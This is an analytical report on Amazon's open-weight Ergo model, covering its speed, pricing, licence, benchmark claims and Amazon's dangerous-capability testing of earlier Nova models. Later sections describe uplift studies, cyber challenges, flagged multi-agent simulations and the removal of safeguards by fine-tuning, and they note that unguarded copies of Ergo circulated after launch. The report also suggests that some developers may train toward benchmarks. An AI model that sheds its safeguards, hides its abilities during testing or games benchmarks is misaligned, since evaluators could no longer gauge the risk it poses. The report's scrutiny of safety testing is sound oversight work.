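Software support was also incomplete at launch. vLLM, another program for servers, could run Ergo only in a preliminary version, and llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, did not support it. Cornelißen concludes that running Ergo privately makes sense mainly for companies that already own or rent the necessary servers and don't want to give their data to a provider. LeMagIT also expected Ergo's size to make it difficult to run on a company's own premises.

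### Why it is fast, and what Trainium3SR adds

A model answers a request in two phases, as Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. The chip can work on many tokens at the same time, using each parameter it reads from memory for all of them, so the speed of this phase depends mostly on how fast the chip can calculate.

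In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The limit here is how fast the chip can read the parameters and the cache from memory.

Ergo's mixture-of-experts design reduces the amount of data the chips must read for each token. At four bits each, the 55 billion parameters Ergo uses for a token take about 27.5 GB. To write 400 tokens a second for one user, the chips would have to read about 11 TB of parameters a second. A dense model of the same total size would need 220 TB a second. The real figures depend on the precision AWS uses and on its software, which may predict several tokens ahead and check them in one pass. Dotson writes that models of similar capacity generally run at less than half Ergo's speed.

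The chips would have to read about 60 TB a second to reach 2,200 tokens a second in the same way. To reach that speed, Trainium3SR divides the work between Trainium3, which handles prefill, and a new kind of chip, which handles decode. Most AI chips keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. The new chip uses static random-access memory (SRAM), which is part of the processor itself. Dotson compares the difference to having a mailbox attached to the house instead of down the street.

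SRAM takes up much more space on a chip than ordinary memory, so each chip can hold only a small part of a model like Ergo. A host needs many chips working together, which makes the extra speed expensive to provide.

The longest reply Ergo can write, 128,000 tokens, takes a little over five minutes at 400 tokens a second and just under one minute at the peak speed of 2,200. The typical speed will be lower than that peak. Agents gain less from faster writing because they also spend time running tests and waiting for other software. On AI SWE, Amazon's own set of programming tasks, Ergo takes an average of 14.3 minutes per task. If half of that time is spent writing, writing 5.5 times as fast would cut the average to about 8.5 minutes.

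Amazon also says Ergo is "50% faster" on these tasks than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Moonshot model, which takes 21.7 minutes per task. This means Ergo can finish about 50% more tasks in a day, with each one taking 34% less time. The average task costs $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi.

AWS calls the 2,200-token service Ergo Turbo. At the beginning of December, it was in limited preview and AWS had not announced a price. AWS planned to add capacity over the following months.

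### What it costs

Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock. AWS charges $0.03 per million for input tokens it has stored from recent requests, a discount that matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. For example, if an agent resends a history of 200,000 tokens 50 times while it works on a program, those 10 million input tokens cost $10 at the normal price but 30 cents if AWS has all of them stored.

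Two days after the launch, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* listed nine providers. Four of them show how similar the offers were:

| Provider | Input, per million tokens | Stored input | Output | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceNet | $0.90 | $0.027 | $2.70 | 1.05 million |
| Amazon Bedrock | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | 1.05 million |
| Featherless | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | 262,000 |
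| Io Net | $1.00 | $0.08 | $3.00 | 1.05 million |

The price of stored input differs most. Io Net's other prices are the same as Amazon's, but the agent's 50 requests would cost 80 cents there. Featherless offers only a quarter of the context window.

AWS may have lower costs than its competitors. Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 now gives better performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, a benchmark for running AI models. They also think makers of competing chips charge "huge markups", which Amazon doesn't have to pay on chips it designs itself.

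Cornelißen notes that in European regions such as Frankfurt and Zurich, AWS offers Ergo on Bedrock only through global routing, so a request may go to a data centre anywhere in the world. AWS says it neither stores customers' data nor uses it for training, but a company that has to keep personal data in the European Union can't use Ergo on Bedrock for that data.

### What the licence allows

Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, called the Amazon Ergo Open-Weights License. Cornelißen, who read its terms, considers it more generous than its name suggests. Anyone may use Ergo commercially and may fine-tune, change, share or sell it without paying Amazon or naming it in the product. Anyone who shares a copy must include the licence.

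The main restriction applies to companies that sell access to Ergo by letting others send it their own requests. Such a company needs a separate contract with Amazon if its revenue reaches $20 million in twelve months. The limit counts all the revenue of the company and its affiliates, not just what it earns from Ergo, so a telephone company with billions in sales would need a contract even to offer Ergo as a small side business. A bank of any size can use Ergo for the support chat in its own app without this contract, because it isn't selling access to the model.

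The clause protects Amazon's income from hosting Ergo. Other large cloud companies can't simply download the model and compete with Bedrock, as they could under a standard open-source licence.

All users also have to follow an acceptable use policy. It forbids fraud and attacks on other people's computer systems, as such policies usually do, and several of its other terms affect ordinary businesses:

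- Companies that use Ergo for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or legal matters have to test it, keep people in charge and inform those who use the product.
- Amazon states that it neither designed nor tested Ergo for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. A company that builds such a product carries the risk itself.
- Users may not deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. Versions without them were already circulating on Hugging Face the day after the launch, and anyone who uses one is breaking the licence.
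- Amazon does not intend Ergo for people under 18.

The licence also forbids using Ergo to reconstruct its training data. It does not explicitly permit or ban training other models on Ergo's output, which a company might do to distil Ergo into a smaller model. It does not specify which country's law applies. For users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the licence is with an Amazon subsidiary in Luxembourg.

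These terms make Ergo open-weight rather than open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, doesn't allow them to discriminate against particular groups or restrict what people use the software for. Amazon's licence does both, through its revenue limit and use policy. Amazon calls Ergo "fully open-weights", which is accurate because anyone can download all the parameters.

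## How capable is Ergo?

Ergo is one of the best open-weight models for programming, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on most public tests. Ergo does better than OpenAI and Anthropic's previous generation of closed models, but current closed models are well ahead of it and score two or three times as high on some of the hardest tasks.

Amazon's ranking claims are true as worded, but they cover only the models Amazon chose to compare. Three of the seven tests behind the claims are Amazon's own private tests, and Amazon also ran all of Ergo's programming tests itself. Independent testers have published only a few results so far, and those rank Ergo lower.

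### What the tests ask for

Many of the scores are pass@1, a strict measure that counts the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task has a pass@1 of 50%, but it would solve 87.5% of them if it had three independent tries at each and needed only one success. Testers often run each task several times and average the results, which reduces the effect of luck without making the test easier.

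Artificial Analysis describes three of the tests that Amazon used:

- In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model has to complete 66 tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Automatic tests then check the result, and the model either passes or fails.
- Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 works the same way, with 70 tasks from five fields.
- AutomationBench-AA consists of 657 office workflows that the model carries out by operating business software. It gets no credit for a task if it breaks one of the rules along the way.

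DeepSWE and FrontierSWE v2 both test software engineering (the "SWE" in their names). Amazon reports pass@1 for DeepSWE and an unspecified "score" for FrontierSWE.

### Ergo and the closed models

The table compares Ergo with Kimi and three closed models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scores come from Amazon's announcement.

| Score, December 2026 | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 |
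|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself, but it took the closed models' FrontierSWE scores and the two Claude scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from public leaderboards. Tools and time limits vary between testers, so a gap of a point or two between scores from different testers is weak evidence that one model is better.

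Ergo is weakest at science. It solved about 15 of the 70 tasks, compared with 25 for Kimi and 49 for Fable. Amazon says Ergo "performs strongly" on this test, which is fair only compared with other open-weight models. Apart from Kimi, none of them solved more than about four.

Amazon's charts make Ergo look slightly better than the full table does because three of them leave out Fable. Including Fable would move Ergo from second to third on DeepSWE and AutomationBench, and from fourth to fifth on Terminal-Bench Science.

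One heading places Ergo "in the mix with the frontier". But Peter DeSantis conceded that Ergo does not match the best closed models, according to a 2 December report in The Register that Cornelißen cites.

Ergo does much better against the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Amazon said that Ergo outperformed both on its private tests, but its results support a broader claim. Across all twelve tests Amazon reported, Ergo won 23 of 24 comparisons with the two older models. It lost only to Opus 4.8, by 0.3 points, on a test of office work.

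### Why do the two software tests disagree?

On DeepSWE, Ergo beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and came within a point of Fable. On FrontierSWE v2, it scored about half as high as they did.

The main reason is probably that DeepSWE no longer separates strong models. GPT-5.5 scored 69.2 on it, and GPT-6 Astra, the next generation, scored 71.2. On FrontierSWE v2, the same two models scored 9.3 and 65.5. If DeepSWE barely distinguishes GPT-5.5 from GPT-6 Astra, it can't show how far Ergo is behind GPT-6 Astra either.

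The tests must also differ in more than difficulty. Opus 4.8 scored 60.1 on DeepSWE, lower than GPT-5.5, but 31.2 on FrontierSWE v2, more than three times GPT-5.5's score. A harder version of the same test would normally have kept the models in the same order.

Task length may explain part of the difference, since Ergo falls further behind on long tasks in Amazon's private tests. On AI SWE, where Ergo takes about 15 minutes per task on average, it scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. On Ultra Long Horizon, Ergo scored 20.5, Opus 60.1 and Fable 72.6.

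Small differences in reliability matter more on longer tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 99.5%, and a single mistake ruins the task. They would complete 82% and 95% of ten-step tasks, but 13% and 61% of hundred-step tasks. This calculation ignores real agents' ability to notice and correct their mistakes, but being better at that also helps most on long tasks.

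Another possible reason is that Amazon trained Ergo on tasks that resemble DeepSWE. Training on tasks like those in a popular benchmark can raise a model's score faster than its general ability. Nothing published shows that Amazon did this. If it did, other developers probably did too, because Kimi's score drops from 77.9 on DeepSWE to 29.3 on FrontierSWE v2, and the score of GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, drops from 69.5 to 30.2.

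A company that wants to hand over long programming projects should therefore give little weight to Ergo's DeepSWE score.

### Is Ergo first or second among open-weight models?

Amazon says that on each of its seven coding tests, Ergo ranks first among the American open-weight models and first or second among all eight open-weight models in the comparison.

| Coding test | Run on | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best of the other six | Ergo's rank |
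|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Amazon's private tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 51.3 (Inkling 2 Small) | 1 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon's private tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 (GLM 5.3) | 1 |
| Code Quality | Amazon's private tasks | 32.1 | 28.1 | 26.6 (Inkling 2 Small) | 1 |
| DeepSWE | Public benchmark | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 (GLM 5.3) | 2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Public benchmark | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 (GLM 5.3) | 1 |
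| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public benchmark | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 (GLM 5.3) | 2 |
| ProgramBench | Public benchmark | 23.5 | 24.1 | 14.8 (GLM 5.3) | 2 |

Both claims are correct. The closest American competitor on every test is Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, and it never scores higher than Ergo.

Kimi is the only open-weight model in the comparison that beats Ergo on any of the seven. Amazon deserves some credit for including it, because Ergo would otherwise have come first on all seven, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* still classed Kimi as proprietary after its release in October.

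Ergo's record is weaker on the public tests alone, where it came first once and second to Kimi three times. Its first place, on FrontierSWE v2, isn't secure, because it led GLM by 1.3 points and GLM's score came from an outside leaderboard, while Amazon tested Ergo itself. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi solved about 42 of the 66 tasks and Ergo about 30, a gap that is unlikely to be luck. Kimi also beat Ergo on all five public tests of science, machine learning and professional work that Amazon reported.

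Ergo beats Kimi in all three comparisons on Amazon's private tests but loses eight of nine on tests from other sources. How the two models compare overall therefore depends partly on how much weight the private tests get.

An advantage of these in-house tasks is that high scores shouldn't come from memorised answers, because Amazon kept the data out of training and other developers have presumably never seen it. The tests also don't simply favour Amazon's model, since Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable beat Ergo on all three.

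But Amazon overstates the value of these tasks when it calls them "the most objective measure" of how Ergo will perform for customers. Amazon selected them, and outsiders can't inspect them or repeat the tests. Keeping tasks out of training also doesn't stop a team from testing several versions of a model on them and releasing the one that scores best. Ergo may have a further advantage if Amazon trained it on other material from the same businesses. The tasks are a good guide to how well Ergo does Amazon's work, but a less reliable guide to how well it would perform for other customers, such as banks.

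Cornelißen points out that Amazon did not compare Ergo with any model from DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models. The omission doesn't contradict Amazon's claim, which covers only the models it compared, but it means the claim doesn't establish Ergo's rank among all open-weight models.

### Office work

Amazon makes no ranking claim for office work as a whole, and Ergo's results there vary.

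The two most reliable scores come from independently run leaderboards. On one of them, AutomationBench-AA, Ergo scored 70.0, just ahead of Opus 5.5 (69.5) and GPT-6 Astra (68.5) but behind Kimi (73.3) and Fable (76.4). Those are good results for a model that customers can download.

The other leaderboard, AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks in which models produce files, as an office worker would. Graders compare pairs of results on success, quality of analysis and presentation, and the models receive Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Ergo's rating was 1,615, above GPT-6 Astra (1,570) and below Kimi (1,672), Fable (1,783) and Opus 5.5 (1,797). On the usual Elo scale, Opus would win about 74% of its comparisons with Ergo, and Kimi about 58%.

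Ergo's worst result was on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work. It scored 86.2, which ranked sixth of the eight open-weight models, behind Kimi, Inkling 2 Small, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. The test is poor evidence of how well Ergo does office work, which is what Amazon sells it for. Less than three points separate first place from sixth, and Fable scored only 84.4, below Ergo and even below the older Opus 4.8. Amazon also used version 1.0 of the test, and Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 2.1.

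### Speed and cost per task

Amazon describes Ergo as "50% faster" than Kimi on AI SWE, which means it took a third less time per task. Ergo also cost 11% less per task ($1.41 versus $1.58). If Amazon averaged the cost over all tasks, including failures, Ergo cost 20% less per solved task ($2.16 versus $2.70). This saving is larger because Ergo solved more tasks than Kimi on Amazon's private test. Ergo solved fewer than Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so if tasks there cost the same $1.41 and $1.58, each solved task would cost $3.05 with Ergo and $2.50 with Kimi.

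Ergo's advantage per task is surprisingly small given its speed and prices. AWS advertises a speed of 400 tokens a second, about five times the 77 that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi in October. But Ergo still takes two thirds as long as Kimi to finish a task, partly because an agent also has to wait for other software.

Ergo cost $1.41 per task, which waiting can't explain. In October, Kimi cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, at least twice Ergo's prices. At those prices, Ergo would have cost at most 79 cents per task if it had used as many tokens as Kimi. It therefore probably used many more, as it also did in Adam Bien's comparison with Claude. Alternatively, Amazon may have run Kimi through a cheaper service.

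Amazon also said that Ergo is twice as fast as comparable models, according to Herrera, who does not name the models or say how speed was measured. Ergo generates tokens about five times as fast as Kimi and finishes tasks about one and a half times as fast. Amazon's announcement compares Ergo's time and cost per task only with Kimi's, so a customer choosing between Ergo and Claude would have to measure the time and cost of each.

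### What independent testers found

Ergo scores 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Kimi scores 47, according to Cornelißen, who took Kimi's score from The Register. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. If all these scores are from the same version of the index, Ergo is about 20 points behind those models, a much larger gap than DeepSWE suggests.

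The current index gives equal weight to knowledge work, programming, science and general ability. The general tests include factual questions, with a penalty for wrong guesses. A model built for software and office work is likely to do worse on such an index than on coding tests. Ergo's weakness in science also lowers its score a lot, since Terminal-Bench Science alone makes up 15% of the total.

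Kimi's page showed a score of 55 in October, but that score came from an older version of the index and can't be compared with Ergo's 38. Nova 2 Pro's estimated score of 14 may also come from a different version, but it is so much lower that Ergo is almost certainly a big improvement on Amazon's earlier models.

Agent Arena's index combines users' experience with data on completed tasks from millions of sessions, so it measures how models do on the work people give them. Ergo scored 1,108 on the index, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). It ranked first among American open-weight models, fourth among all open-weight models and 32nd overall.

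Ergo's lead over Inkling 2 Small was only four points. The gap was far wider in Amazon's tests, where Ergo scored 46.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Inkling scored 12.9. Users may mostly give agents easier work, on which the two models do about equally well. Inkling is better at general chat and uses 17 billion parameters per token, less than a third as many as Ergo.

Ergo did best on price. Its median cost in Agent Arena was 28 cents per task, about 40% less than the 47 cents for MiniMax-M4, previously the cheapest open-weight model on that measure. Ergo's cost in Amazon's test was much higher, at $1.41, probably because Amazon's engineering tasks are often larger than users' requests and because a median is less affected by a few very expensive tasks.

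## How does Amazon test its models for dangerous capabilities?

Before it releases an advanced model, Amazon tests whether the model could seriously help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, attack computer systems or automate AI research. It published detailed results for Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite and judged both safe to release. Those judgements relied partly on filters that Amazon runs on its own servers, and a downloaded copy of Ergo doesn't include those filters. Ergo's results on the same tests are unclear.

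### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published its rules, the Frontier Model Safety Framework, around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It promised to review them at least once a year, but it was still testing against the 2025 version in January 2026 and does not seem to have published a newer one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, commented on the framework before publication and later reviewed some of the tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with similar policies.

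The framework sets a "critical capability threshold" for each of three risks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Risk | A model crosses the threshold if it can | Outside reviewer of the Nova tests |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Give a non-expert enough interactive help to reliably produce and use such a weapon, beyond what public research and tools offer | Nemesys Insights |
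| Cyberattacks | Enable a moderately skilled person to find new, high-value security flaws and automate attacks on them, beyond what public research and tools offer | None named |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks | METR |

Amazon defines the thresholds in words and sets no test scores for them, so evaluators must judge whether a model has crossed one. The threshold for AI research is so high that a model could do nine tenths of a laboratory's research without crossing it, as long as people had to do the rest.

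Amazon promises to proceed as follows:

1. During training and before release, it looks for the most a model can do in each area. It uses automated benchmarks, red teaming (in which experts try to get harmful results out of the model) and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search.
2. If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report this to the senior vice president in charge of the model team (now Peter DeSantis), the chief security officer and Amazon's lawyers.
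3. Amazon adds safeguards, such as filters and tighter security for the weights, and tests whether they work.
4. Senior leaders decide whether to release the model. If the safeguards don't reduce the risk enough, Amazon holds the model back until it has found better ones.
5. Amazon publishes information about the safety evaluation in connection with the launch.

Crossing a threshold therefore delays a release but doesn't rule it out, and nobody outside Amazon has a veto.

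### Nova Premier

Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team published *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) in July 2025, more than two months after Premier's release. The team first tested the model on benchmarks of biological and chemical knowledge. The table also includes scores for Nova 2 Lite, which the team tested later.

| Score in % | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
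|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-Bench | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 | 30 | 29 |

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could be useful for making weapons. In ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, the model has to correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. The virology test is about experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on it, and Premier and Nova 2 Lite both score higher. Amazon left this test out of its 2025 paper on Premier and published Premier's score six months later, in the paper on Nova 2 Lite. Answering written questions is much easier than doing the laboratory work, so a high score doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through that work.

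Nemesys Insights then asked Premier 120 biology questions, and three experts scored each answer. Premier refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected 18%, and answered the other 78 directly. The experts said it should definitely have refused 44 of those 78. Amazon gives the failure rate as 61%, which implies that about 72 of the 120 questions should definitely have been refused. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

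Nemesys concluded that Premier had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing the biological threshold, which is less reassuring than Amazon's own summary, "safe for public release". The study covered no chemical, radiological or nuclear questions. It also did not compare people who had Premier with people who didn't, so it couldn't measure uplift as the framework defines it.

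For cyberattacks, the team used 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Premier had more security knowledge than Nova Pro but did no better at the challenges. In one challenge, it planned the attack correctly, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the working code. Krishna and colleagues treat this as a sign of safety, but Amazon promises in its framework to find the most a model can do, so the filter should have been off.

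Amazon's own security staff did the rest of the cyber testing. They tried to get Premier to write malware that security software wouldn't detect, and to find flaws in old versions of open-source programs. They judged Premier below the threshold, partly because the filters intervened. The paper gives no figures for these tests.

In the tests of AI research, Premier had to carry out engineering tasks on its own, such as repairing a language model with damaged parameters. Premier worked out the damaged model's dimensions from error messages, but the version it submitted crashed. METR checked the records of six tasks and found that every solution either failed or was much worse than the reference solution.

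Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed. Automated judges flagged behaviour for review in 56 of Premier's simulations and 33 of Nova Pro's. Amazon reviewed these cases and decided that none crossed a threshold.

METR agreed that Premier was below the threshold for AI research, and thought better prompts or modest fine-tuning would probably not change that. But it noted that filters had been active in the simulations, and recommended repeating some tests without safeguards in case the model could do more than it had shown.

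### Nova 2

In its technical report on Nova 2, Amazon says the family has built-in safety measures and guardrails. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) published detailed results for Nova 2 Lite in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* in January 2026, the month after the model's launch. They consider the results a guide to Nova Act too, since it runs on a version of the same model. Amazon said it would publish reports on further Nova models as they became generally available, but Nova 2 Pro and Omni apparently never did.

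Nova 2 Lite's CBRN testing was much more thorough than Premier's. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants and placed the model below the overall threshold. However, it found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, because the model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for these topics. It did not publish the size of the effect, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

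Nova 2 Lite improved on Nova Pro by 7.5% in the 40 security challenges. If that means percentage points, it solved three more. Most of the gains were on easy challenges, and the model often needed hints. One success involved RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its two prime factors. In this challenge the number was prime, so there was nothing to split and anyone could calculate the private key. Nova 2 Lite found the mistake and wrote a program that decrypted the message. In harder challenges it often found the flaw but couldn't turn it into a working attack.

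The testers also used Hack The Box, a service with realistic practice networks. They let the model work alone, then gave it extra information where it had failed, and finally had people work alongside it. They saw only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, and placed the model below the threshold. But Krishna and colleagues define that threshold inconsistently. In one place they say it means enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit serious flaws, while the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. A model could cross the framework's threshold and still be of little use to a non-expert.

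On AI research, Nova 2 Lite again looked far from the threshold. One task required it to train a language model, but it tried out several designs without training any of them. METR agreed with Amazon's conclusion, relying mainly on records and scores from Amazon. It also received information that helped rule out a serious underestimate of the model's abilities. The paper mentions multi-agent stress tests but gives no results for them, although Premier had done worse than Nova Pro in the earlier simulations. It also does not mention whether Amazon repeated any tests without safeguards, as METR had recommended.

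Neither paper includes tests of a model fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. The framework lists resistance to malicious fine-tuning among Amazon's existing protections, but the papers don't show how well this protection works.

### What Amazon has disclosed, and what is missing for Ergo

Amazon has been fairly open about the Nova tests. It named its outside reviewers and published some unfavorable results for Premier, such as the 61% failure rate. Its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme run by the OECD, describes the same thresholds and methods.

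Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on how much they disclose. In its December 2025 *Amazon Transparency Report*, the center gave Amazon a point for explaining how it acquires training data. Amazon's methods include crawling the web, generating data with software, and having people write or label examples. This is more detail than the first Nova technical report gave, but it has little bearing on how dangerous a model is.

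The framework's tests apply to every frontier model Amazon develops, and Amazon calls Ergo one, so Ergo should have gone through them. Ten weeks before the launch, Amazon publicly called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards for AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

Even so, press coverage of Ergo's launch mentions no test results on weapons, cyberattacks or automated research, and no separate report like the two Nova papers seems to have appeared in the first few days. Amazon may still have run the tests, since both Nova papers came out weeks after the models they describe. But in the framework, Amazon promises to provide information in connection with the launch and suggests putting it in the model's documentation. A company that plans to run Ergo should look for the results in the model card on Hugging Face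 and ask Amazon for anything that is missing.

The Nova results can't substitute for tests of Ergo. Ergo is much better at programming than any Nova model, and programming skill helps with finding and exploiting security flaws. The Nova papers also came from the Nova Responsible AI team, and it is unclear whether that team tests models from Frontier Model Research.

### What open weights change

When a customer uses a model on Bedrock, Amazon can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the customer. It can also watch for suspicious patterns of use. Amazon can't do any of this when a copy of Ergo runs on someone else's computer. The copy still tends to refuse whatever Amazon trained it to refuse, but its owner can remove that tendency by fine-tuning. Copies without safeguards were circulating within a day of the launch.

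A filter, rather than the model itself, stopped Premier from finishing an attack in a security challenge, and Amazon dealt with Nova 2 Lite's radiological uplift by improving filters and monitoring. If Amazon had found the same uplift in Ergo, those measures would have covered only people using Ergo through Amazon.

In its framework, Amazon promises to guard the weights of any model that crosses a threshold, because someone who had them could remove the safeguards. It can't guard weights it has already published, so releasing an open-weight model fits the framework's purpose only if the model stays below every threshold with its filters off and after hostile fine-tuning. The tests that METR recommended for Premier are therefore essential for a model like Ergo.

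Amazon also can't withdraw Ergo as it did Premier, which ran only on Amazon's servers. Other companies already host Ergo. If somebody later discovers a dangerous ability, Amazon can remove Ergo from Bedrock and publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

Ergo's size offers some protection. In *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, Gupta writes that a suitable server with eight Nvidia chips costs $400,000 to $500,000. Most individuals can't afford that, but they can rent one. In one test Gupta describes, running Ergo on a rented server cost about twice as much as using it on Bedrock.

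### The case for releasing the weights

Open weights also help people who want to make models safer. METR had to ask Amazon to test Premier without its filters, and its review of Nova 2 Lite relied on what Amazon chose to share. Anyone with the hardware can run those tests on Ergo, study how it works inside, or fine-tune it to find out how dangerous it could become. They can publish the results even if Amazon objects, and companies that run Ergo can add their own, better filters.

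This makes it more likely that someone will find a problem, but only after the release, when people already have copies. It would be safer for Amazon to give outside testers the unfiltered model before publishing the weights.

The other argument is that withholding Ergo would achieve little because comparable models are already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, does better than Ergo on most public tests, so someone looking for technical help with a weapon would have little reason to prefer Ergo. This is a good argument about general ability. But none of the test results Amazon published for the two models measures help with weapons or cyberattacks, and models with similar scores can differ in how readily they give such help.

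Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks already contain a version of this argument, since they count only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The framework gives internet search as an example of such a tool. If Kimi also counts, a model could give a beginner a lot of dangerous help and stay below the threshold, as long as Kimi gives just as much. Each new open-weight model would then make the next one easier to approve, even if people with any of these models could do far more harm than people with a search engine.
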